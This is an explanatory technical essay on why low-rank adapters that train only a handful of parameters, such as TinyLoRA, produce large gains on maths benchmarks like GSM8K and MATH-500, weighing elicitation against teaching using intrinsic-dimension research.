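# Why low-rank fine-tuning of very few parameters can yield large task gains

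## What a low-rank adapter changes, and the rival explanations of its gains

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training only 13 parameters. Its score on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a narrower task. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the model. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes those numbers and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. Engineers adopted it because it saves memory. An adapter of thirteen numbers cannot store a multiplication table, let alone a method for solving word problems, so nearly everything behind the higher score must already have been in the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning.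 The rival explanations disagree about how the training made use of what was already there.

### The low-rank update

A language model represents text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its layers transform these vectors, mostly by multiplying them by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers learned in training. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. It turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into another of the same length, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the original.

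LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Their method leaves the matrix W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 8, A is an 8 × 4,096 matrix that reduces the input to 8 numbers, and B is a 4,096 × 8 matrix that maps those 8 numbers to 4,096 outputs. The adapter therefore trains rank × (input width + output width) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this count with the same matrix sizes. The count is 65,536 at rank 8, about 0.4% of the full matrix, and 8,192 at rank 1.

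The adapter is easiest to picture at rank 1, where A is a single row and B a single column. It computes one number, how far the input points in the direction given by A, and adds that multiple of B to the output. Although A and B contain few trained numbers, their product BA is a full-size grid that can shift all 16.8 million weights at once. It cannot shift them independently, because at rank 1 they all move in one coordinated pattern. The rank is the number of such patterns available.

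Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until training begins. After training, an engineer can permanently add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as the base model.

Even so, ordinary LoRA trains far more than 13 numbers. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, and each of these 224 matrices needs its own A and B. Some of the matrices are much wider than 4,096. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a total of about 3 million for this model at rank 1. The model's width sets this minimum however easy the task is, and training fewer numbers requires a different construction.

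### Learning from answers and learning from attempts

An adapter is only a place to put changes. The training method decides which changes go there, and two methods dominate this subject.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. For a question x with a written solution y, training lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model assigns to each solution token given the question and the preceding tokens. The loss weights every token equally and doesn't distinguish the tokens that make the answer correct, so SFT always trains style and content together. If the example solution opens with a polite phrase, the model has to learn the phrase along with the arithmetic.

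Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), uses no example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, typically returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This program replaces the second neural network, trained to imitate human ratings, that earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on. Training then makes the tokens of rewarded attempts more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches it by luck and bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. A correct answer gets no reward if it appears in a part of the output that the program does not check.

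GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the most common algorithm for RLVR. For each question, the model samples a group of attempts. The algorithm computes each attempt's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's weight. Another term limits how far the model can drift in one step, and a second limits how far it can drift from its starting point, though some experimenters drop the second.

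If all four attempts fail, the rewards are equal, the weights are zero and the attempts produce no update. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical failure of the method. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. I would not rely on this as evidence that RLVR can only bring out abilities the base model already has, because a model that improves on easy problems may start to solve a few harder ones, which then provide a training signal too.

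### Word problems and bare sums

The opening example uses GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find how many she sells altogether. It should write that 48 / 2 = 24, then that 48 + 24 = 72.

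MATH is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and graded their difficulty from 1 to 5. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. There is one way to choose two yellows and six ways to choose two different colours, so the answer is 7. The scoring program looks for the 7 inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The program accepts some differences in notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2, but a model gets no credit for writing the right number outside the box.

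Both tests let a model work in steps, unlike bare arithmetic such as 226 − 68 =. Llama-3-8B stores whole numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, so it has to produce 158 in one pass through its layers. On a word problem it can write an intermediate result, such as 24, and use it in the next step. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family scored 20.6% on GSM8K when trained to write out solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. The same year, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when they wrote a solution first, presumably because the solutions were so often wrong.

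An explanation of an adapter's gains on word problems may not hold for bare sums. An adapter could raise a GSM8K score without improving a single calculation, by getting the model to write out its steps or to write more of them. There is hardly any room for that on a bare sum. Once the model reliably answers with only a number, further gains have to come from getting the number right.

### Prompt formats and circuits

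The prompt format is how the question is worded, plus any worked examples and instructions about how to answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct sums in the form "Calculate: num1+num2 = ". The same weights could have a different success rate if the sum were written as a question in words or placed after three solved examples. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) prints two contrasting formats. One requires reasoning inside "think" tags and then an answer inside "answer" tags, and the other requires a direct answer with no explanation.

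A chat template is the part of the format that marks whose turn it is. Around "What is 226 − 68?" the software adds markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the model's turn. Developers train a chat model on one template. If an experimenter leaves the template out for a chat model, or uses one with a pretrained-only model (one with no instruction training), the score can drop for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to subtract.

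The counterpart inside the model is the circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. The main components are attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at a single position. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the circuit for problems like 226 − 68 = in Llama-3-8B. They ran the model on that problem but replaced one component's output with what the same component had produced on 21 + 17 =. If the swap made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model build up the answer. When they kept this circuit and set everything else to its average output, the model kept 96% of its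 performance by their measure. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a simpler transformer, where attention retrieves the operands (7 and 9, for instance) and an MLP layer adds them.

The MLP layers in Llama-3-8B subtract by combining many rough rules, rather than by column subtraction. One neuron responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, others respond to other patterns, and the model gives an answer such as 158 because it fits many of them. Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and had fine-tuned none of the four models on arithmetic. The models therefore have a working, if untidy, way to do arithmetic before any adapter is added.

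### Three explanations

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, provide two terms for describing the dispute, elicitation and teaching. Elicitation brings out an ability that the model had but did not readily show, while teaching gives it an ability that it lacked. They warn that both can start from the same test score and raise it, so comparing scores before and after training cannot tell them apart.

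The most modest explanation is that the adapter only corrects how the model gives its answer. Perhaps the base model works out that Tom has 7 choices but doesn't put the answer in the required box, or runs on until it hits the length limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the usual extraction of final answers brittle for this reason. If this explains the whole gain, a more lenient checker or a clearer instruction should recover most of it without training, and a person reading the base model outputs that were marked wrong should find many right answers. The gain should also come early in training. Donoway and colleagues show in toy models that learning a format produces a short burst of progress at the start, separate from learning an ability.

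The adapter may instead select or strengthen a computation that the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already stored and only the style has to change, with longer outputs as the likely example. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) gives more concrete evidence for bare arithmetic problems. In the original Llama-7B, the input "3+5=" activates a neuron in a late layer whose output favours "8", "eight" and "VIII". After LoRA training on two-digit arithmetic, the late neurons that matter most for the answer were more strongly active. This fits the strengthening explanation well, but the test favoured that explanation, because the model already got 97% of two-digit additions right and had little left to learn there, though it got only 51% of divisions right.

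Hu and colleagues had seen a hint of the same thing in GPT-3. They compared a rank-4 update with the frozen matrix it modified and found that the update strengthened directions already weakly present in the matrix by a factor of about 21. They interpreted this as amplifying features that pretraining had learned but not emphasized. That interpretation is reasonable, but the pretrained model may have used those directions for something else, so the measurement does not rule out that fine-tuning gave them a new function.

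If the selection explanation is right, the base model should already succeed on some attempts when it tries a problem many times, and training should mainly make those successes more frequent. A well-chosen prompt, with worked examples or a request for steps, should also close much of the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one. But a better prompt may raise the score by fixing the layout of the answer or by triggering a better method, so the higher score alone doesn't separate formatting from selection. A lenient checker tests the formatting explanation more cleanly, because it doesn't change what the model writes.

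The remaining possibility is that training builds a new computation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this happens in RLVR. By getting better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, a model learns to chain them into solutions that were absent before. If so, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails under any reasonable prompt and however often it tries. The usual measure, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct), should rise even when k is large. The circuit should change as well. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematical tasks mostly altered the connections between components and seldom brought in new components. This rearrangement could count as either elicitation or teaching, depending in practice on whether any prompt could have made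 the base model do the same thing.

An adapter's small size is some evidence against the view that it teaches the model something new. It is too small to store a large body of new facts, and Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, such as one in a different language from the one used in pretraining. But a small adapter could still make a few well-placed changes that connect abilities the model already has.

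More than one explanation can apply. A single training run might teach a model to use the box, make it write longer solutions and improve its subtraction, and each change could account for some of the fifteen points. The shares probably differ between models. The developers of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pretrained those models on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Thinking Machines therefore used Llama-3.1-8B for its GSM8K and MATH experiments, but the 13-number result comes from Qwen2.5.

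## Experiments that cut the number of trained parameters

Researchers can investigate how large a change a model needs by shrinking the adapter until the gains disappear. They have tried adapters ranging from hundreds of millions of trained parameters down to one. The smallest adapter that preserves the gains depends heavily on the model, and also on whether the experimenters score the model's most probable answer or a random sample of its answers.

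### Ordinary LoRA, down to rank 1

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. In supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, high-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as if they had run out of capacity.

The company concluded from these runs that an adapter must meet two conditions to match full fine-tuning. It must cover all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, although each trained about 250 million parameters. The adapter must also have enough capacity to store what the model needs to learn from the training data. Reinforcement learning requires little capacity because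 each attempt produces only one score.

In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH with an algorithm close to GRPO, the Llama-3.1-8B base model reached the same peak accuracy with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. The adapter trained a few million parameters instead of all 8 billion. Thinking Machines then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, and the learning curves at different ranks nearly coincided with the curve for full fine-tuning. Adapter training and full fine-tuning both led the model to write longer solutions and to backtrack and check its work more often.

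Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion about rank 1. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already had supervised training on reasoning. It averaged 40.5% on six mathematics tests before RLVR and 44.9% after RLVR that trained all its parameters. An adapter of rank 32 reached 42.5%, while one of rank 1 stayed at 40.5%. VeRA, a method that freezes two random matrices and trains only the vectors that rescale them, reached 40.7%. Yin, Wu and colleagues infer that RLVR needs a minimum trainable capacity to change a model's reasoning.

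That inference is shaky. The main comparison used one learning rate (the step size of training) for every method, and Yin and colleagues tried only lower rates as alternatives. Thinking Machines had found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so the small adapters may have learned too slowly. Results for IA³, another of the tested adapters, show that bad training can lower scores too. IA³ starts out behaving exactly like the base model, which scores 40.5%, but it fell to 22.3% after training. A shortage of parameters can't explain that drop, because IA³ could have kept the base model's score by not changing.

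The differences are also small. Rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, and training only the model's normalization layers, which trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter, gave 41.8%. Still, the result may reflect a real property of this kind of model. Its earlier training on reasoning may have already produced the gains that a tiny adapter could provide, leaving only improvements that need more capacity.

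### From LoRA-XS to TinyLoRA

Ordinary LoRA learns its directions from scratch, which requires training millions of parameters even at rank 1. Morris and colleagues avoided this by building on LoRA-XS, an earlier method that takes its directions from the frozen weight matrix.

It finds them by singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a weight matrix into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the input, the matching column of U is a direction in the output, and the matching number on the diagonal of Σ is a strength. For each pair of directions, the matrix multiplies the input's component along the V direction by the strength, which gives the amount of the U direction to add to the output. The pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few amplify their inputs most.

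LoRA-XS keeps only the r strongest pairs, freezes them, and places a small trainable matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At r = 2, R holds four numbers. Setting its top-left number to 0.1 and the rest to zero makes the strongest pair in W 10% stronger. Setting only the top-right number to 0.1 instead sends some of the input's component along the second input direction to the first output direction, a link that the decomposition of W does not contain. LoRA-XS can therefore change W only by strengthening, weakening or cross-connecting its dominant directions.

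LoRA-XS trains r² parameters for each adapted matrix, regardless of the model's width. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, so at r = 1 LoRA-XS trains 196 parameters.

TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13-number result, goes lower in two steps. It first replaces the free matrix R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each Pᵢ contains random numbers that are set before training and never change. Training adjusts only the weights v₁ to vᵤ, which form the vector v (unrelated to the matrix V). Suppose u is 1 and P₁ contains 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Setting v₁ to 0.1 gives R the values 0.05, −0.12, 0.03 and 0.08. Training can scale this pattern or reverse its sign, but it cannot change one entry without changing the others.

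One number per matrix would still make 196, so the second step is to let several matrices share the same v. If about fifteen matrices share each number, 13 numbers cover the whole model, and if all 196 share one vector, the adapter can be a single number. Morris and colleagues found that sharing worked better among matrices at a similar depth than among matrices of the same type. They also found that r = 2 worked best. Keeping more of the frozen directions lowered accuracy, perhaps because a short vector is harder to train when each of its numbers has so many effects at once.

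The 13 trained parameters take up 26 bytes, but applying them also requires the base model, which is needed to compute U, Σ and V, and the same random matrices used in training. Changing any one of the 13 parameters changes the weights of every matrix in its group.

### TinyLoRA's results under GRPO

The experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and reported the best result, averaged over three random seeds. Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training a single parameter raised it by about 4 points, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%.

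The models in a second group of runs were trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six sets: GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH test set), Minerva Math (university course problems), and three sets of competition problems (OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23). The last column below gives the share of the full-training gain that each adapter recovered. For the adapter with 13 trained parameters, the share is (50.1 − 40.3) / (55.2 − 40.3), or about 66%.

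| Model | Trained numbers | Six-test average (%) | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 40.3 | – |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 32.7 | – |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | all 3.1 billion | 48.0 | 100% |

The averages need care because nearly two thirds of the 7B model's gain with 13 trained parameters comes from AIME24 and AMC23, which have only 70 problems between them. One more correct answer on AMC23 raises its score by 2.5 points. The 500 problems of MATH-500 give firmer evidence. There the model rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, about 74% of the full gain. On Minerva Math, 13 parameters recovered only 11% of the gain, while 196 recovered 88%. It is unclear what the extra parameters did, but they mattered more for Minerva's course problems than for the other benchmarks.

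Morris and colleagues also took the untrained and fully trained scores from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo, without running those models again. Each share in the table therefore compares scores from two different experiments. If the untrained model had scored higher in the newer experiment, the gain from training 13 parameters would be smaller.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their peak. The table shows this for two sizes, and Morris and colleagues report the same trend across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, though this extrapolates far beyond any model they trained. Factors other than size also matter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, is the same size as the 7B model in the table, but training 196 parameters recovered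 only 29% of its gain, and training 392 recovered 70%.

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. With about 100 trained parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 60% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest differences in architecture and pretraining as possible causes, and note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. If it had, the tiny adapters worked best where the base model already had the most relevant knowledge, which would favour the elicitation explanation. Results from Qwen2.5 would then also be a poor guide to other models.

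### Training a random handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained parameters chosen at random, whereas TinyLoRA chooses its directions with some care. Training ten to a hundred random parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained-only model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, and for reasoning models.

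A logistic curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. This S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. For example, a hypothetical curve on a logarithmic parameter scale that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Such a curve has no sharp threshold below which fine-tuning stops working. Each tenfold increase in parameters recovers more of the gap, but the last few percent require far more parameters than the first half.

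The study treats each trained parameter as part of a code for reaching knowledge already in the model. It proposes that the relation between parameter count and recovered performance could help distinguish elicitation from teaching, because a task the model can already do should require training few parameters. The idea is sensible, but the study measures the performance gap from a pretrained-only model, which may fail a task because it hasn't learned what form the answer should take. Learning the form could account for much of the first 50% of the gap. A low parameter count would then show that the format was easy to learn, but not how well the model could do the task.

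### Ten models and a search without gradients

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied TinyLoRA to ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, using 2,098 training runs. Unlike the original, their version shares one vector v across all the matrices in a model, so the length of v is the total number of trained parameters. It also uses a fixed rule to set the learning rate and limits answers to 1,024 tokens. They do not claim to match the original accuracies.

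Training very few parameters also produced large gains in Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained-only model. GRPO training raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.9 points with 4 parameters and by 16.9 points with 256. LoRA at rank 32, with 81 million parameters, raised it by 28.5 points. The two smaller gains were about 24% and 59% of LoRA's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 8.5, 21.7 and 30.4 points in the same three settings.

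Training at most 4 parameters with GRPO had little effect on the other model families, changing the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by no more than 1.9 points. One possible reason is that training provided very little signal. These models solved only 1 to 3% of their training problems, and in 90 to 97% of the groups all four attempts earned the same reward and so produced no update, compared with 43% of the groups for Qwen2.5-7B.

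A second training method in the same study tests that explanation. With only a few numbers to set, Kulkarni and colleagues could drop gradients altogether and treat the problem as tuning a few dials. Their method, a form of Bayesian optimization, repeats a short cycle:

1. Load one setting of v into the model, have it answer 256 fresh training problems once each, and count the correct answers.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the counts so far. This is a statistical model that estimates the pass rate, with a margin of error, for settings not yet tried.
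3. Draw one plausible pass-rate curve from that model and pick the setting where the curve is highest, looking only in a region around the best setting found so far.
4. Widen the region after a run of improvements and narrow it after a run of failures. If it becomes very small, start again elsewhere.

The search stays within the distance GRPO could have travelled in the same number of steps, and it uses the same frozen directions and random matrices. Any difference in the outcome therefore comes from how each method finds v. The search needs about 30% of GRPO's computation because it does not backpropagate through the model.

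On Qwen2.5-7B, the search did at least as well as GRPO when there were very few parameters. It gained 5.8 points on MATH-500 with one parameter, 7.1 with two and 10.3 with four, while GRPO gained 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9. The advantage disappeared by eight parameters, and at 256 the search fell behind on average because its budget of trials was too small for that many parameters. These gains therefore do not depend on anything specific to GRPO. For this model, good settings exist along random directions, and a procedure that uses only the number of correct answers can find them.

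On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-7B, the search learned from every attempt, but its best average gain on GSM8K or MATH-500 with up to 4 parameters was only 2.7 points. A lack of usable GRPO groups therefore cannot fully explain the poor results on these models. At least two of them could be trained with more parameters, since LoRA at rank 32 raised GSM8K accuracy by 18.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 19.4 on Mistral-7B. DeepSeek-7B gained only about 2 points even at rank 32. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that, for Llama and Mistral, the useful directions are apparently missing from TinyLoRA's small random selection.

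For Qwen2.5-7B at r = 2, LoRA-XS would train four numbers in each of 196 matrices, or 784 in total. A TinyLoRA adapter with 4 shared parameters can move in only 4 random directions in that 784-dimensional space, and a new random seed gives 4 new ones, so the result depends partly on luck. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some searches found a gain of several points and others missed it. Hardware also matters, because SVD leaves the sign of each pair of singular vectors arbitrary and different graphics processors produce different signs. The same seed can therefore give different directions on another machine unless the experimenters store the original ones, as they did here.

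The newer study's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cast the most doubt on the headline 13-parameter result, which used the same model. The model scored 90.9% on GSM8K before any training, and adapters of up to 4 parameters added at most 0.4 points. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 75.4% when it always took the most probable next token, slightly above the 74.6% that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 parameters. The two teams used different prompts and test software, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a gain that depends this much on the untrained model's score is weak evidence that the adapter improved the model's mathematics.

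### Sampled answers and greedy answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. GRPO requires sampling because it trains the model on differences between attempts at the same problem. But people often use the trained model with greedy decoding, and Kulkarni and colleagues scored their models both ways. Below, the sampled scores are averages over four answers to each problem, and the gains come from training with GRPO.

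| Model and test | Decoding | Untrained (%) | Gain, 4 parameters | Gain, 256 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | sampled | 64.9 | +6.9 | +15.6 |
| | greedy | 88.0 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | sampled | 43.5 | +6.9 | +16.9 |
| | greedy | 64.0 | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | sampled | 46.4 | +11.2 | +30.5 |
| | greedy | 68.8 | +7.9 | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | sampled | 44.9 | +8.5 | +21.7 |
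| | greedy | 64.2 | +4.4 | +4.5 |

Most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain disappears under greedy decoding. Training 256 numbers raised its sampled score on MATH-500 to 60.4%, below the 64.0% that the untrained model scores with greedy decoding. On GSM8K, the trained model scored 80.5% with sampling, while the untrained model scored 88.0% with greedy decoding. The simplest explanation is that the adapter made the model more likely to sample the answers that were already most probable. On this reading, training selected among existing computations, or perhaps only made formatting more reliable, since sampling can cause formatting errors as easily as calculation errors.

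The gradient-free search can optimize greedy accuracy directly. When it did so with 4 parameters, Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.4 points on MATH-500 and lost 1.4 on GSM8K. Little greedy accuracy could be gained within the directions available to the search, so training only on sampled answers may not explain GRPO's small greedy gains.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, kept 11.3 points of its 30.5-point GSM8K gain under greedy decoding, so adjusting 256 numbers did change some of the model's most probable answers from wrong to right. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the search raised greedy GSM8K accuracy from 41.5% by 27.3 points with just two parameters. Part of this gain arose because the untrained model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and a small change in one direction could stop the repetition. The model may well have been able to solve those problems before training.

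The Llama and Mistral gains from rank-32 LoRA were also measured with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the gain of nearly 19 points on Llama-3.1-8B cannot come from making sampling less random. It could still come from better formatting or better methods, but the adapter that produced it was of ordinary size.

### What a parameter count can establish

If an adapter with 13 trained parameters reaches a certain accuracy, then 13 are enough for that model and those frozen directions, though another adapter might need fewer. A low score doesn't show that an adapter has too few parameters, because it can also result from the training method or the choice of directions. With two parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO gained 2.2 points on MATH-500, while the gradient-free search gained 7.1 in the same space. The low scores for Llama and Mistral probably reflect the choice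 of directions.

The bound applies only to what fine-tuning added. TinyLoRA takes its directions from the pretrained weights, and its 13 trained parameters set how far the weights move along combinations of those directions.

We also can't infer what the training does from the number of trained parameters. Training two parameters could stop a repetition loop, make sampling less erratic, lead the model to write longer solutions, or connect two abilities it had never used together. The answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed that the training at least stopped a repetition loop.

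## Why a change in few dimensions can move accuracy a lot

For many tasks, fine-tuning a model along a few hundred or a few thousand directions works nearly as well as fine-tuning all of its billions of weights. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable directions that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning performance, usually 90%.

### Training inside a random slice

The method for measuring it comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They wrote the weights of a network as

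θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of the model's D starting weights, z is a short vector of d trained numbers, and P is a fixed random D × d matrix that spreads each trained number over all the weights. Training starts at z = 0 and changes only z. The experimenter repeats the run with larger d until the score reaches 90% of what full training achieves. TinyLoRA has the same form, except that its fixed directions come partly from the model's weight matrices.

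Li and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why this can work. A list of 1,000 numbers has to meet ten requirements: the first hundred numbers must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, you can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. A random ten-dimensional slice through the space therefore almost surely contains a solution, while a nine-dimensional slice almost surely doesn't. Similarly, a random line in three-dimensional space almost surely hits a given plane but misses a given line.

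Real networks have less exact requirements. Near a good setting, their loss typically rises steeply along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so the slice mainly has to contain a point close to that setting along the steep directions. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the number of dimensions needed when the loss has a simple bowl shape. The number depends on how steep the bowl is and on which directions separate the starting weights from the solution. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that every large network can be trained by adjusting only a few thousand numbers.

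On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that a network with 199,210 weights reached the 90% mark with 750 trained numbers. When they varied the size of such networks by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network had to memorize an arbitrary digit for each of 50,000 images, it needed 190,000 trained numbers, nearly four per image. Learning a regular rule can take far fewer dimensions than memorizing a list of unrelated facts.

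### Pretraining lowers the dimension

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, using a variant that also trains one scaling factor per layer. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 trained numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, on a dataset with about 3,700 training pairs. It needed 774 on a dataset of 363,000 question pairs. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two datasets.

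They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimensions kept falling as pretraining went on, although the pretraining data included none of the task datasets. Harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout.

Larger models generally needed fewer dimensions, a trend that Morris and colleagues later saw with TinyLoRA. The models that Aghajanyan and colleagues compared differed in pretraining recipe as well as size. Size alone is also an unlikely cause, because it made almost no difference in the networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch. A more plausible reason is that larger pretrained models have already learned more features that a new task can use.

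Aghajanyan and colleagues treat the trained numbers as a short description of the task, readable only by someone who has the pretrained model. This also helps explain why fine-tuning on a few thousand examples need not overfit. They prove that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

where m is the number of training examples. For the 207 numbers and 3,700 sentence pairs, the square root is about 0.24. The bound leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it gives no actual error rate, and it covers only models trained inside the slice.

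Their measure needs care when applied to mathematics, because the threshold is 90% of the final score, not 90% of the gain. If full fine-tuning takes a model to 95% on GSM8K, the threshold is 85.5%. A model that starts at 90.9%, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in the runs by Kulkarni and colleagues, passes it before any training and so has an intrinsic dimension of zero. The measure also counts parameters used to learn the answer format. RoBERTa began each task with a random output layer, so some of the 207 numbers must have gone into learning how to report a yes or a no.

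*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) also suggests that there are many good settings near a pretrained model. In its RLVR experiments, training a random 1% of the weights matched full training, and many different random selections worked. But 1% of a large model is still millions of parameters, so this is little evidence about adapters with only a dozen.

### How the style of the solutions changes the dimension

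For word problems, the dimension depends heavily on what the model learns to write. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the solutions it trained on. They had a larger model (Gemma-3 27B in all but one case) write solutions to the GSM8K training questions in different styles, and discarded those with wrong answers. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on the pretrained-only Gemma-3 1B and 4B models, using 14 styles in all.

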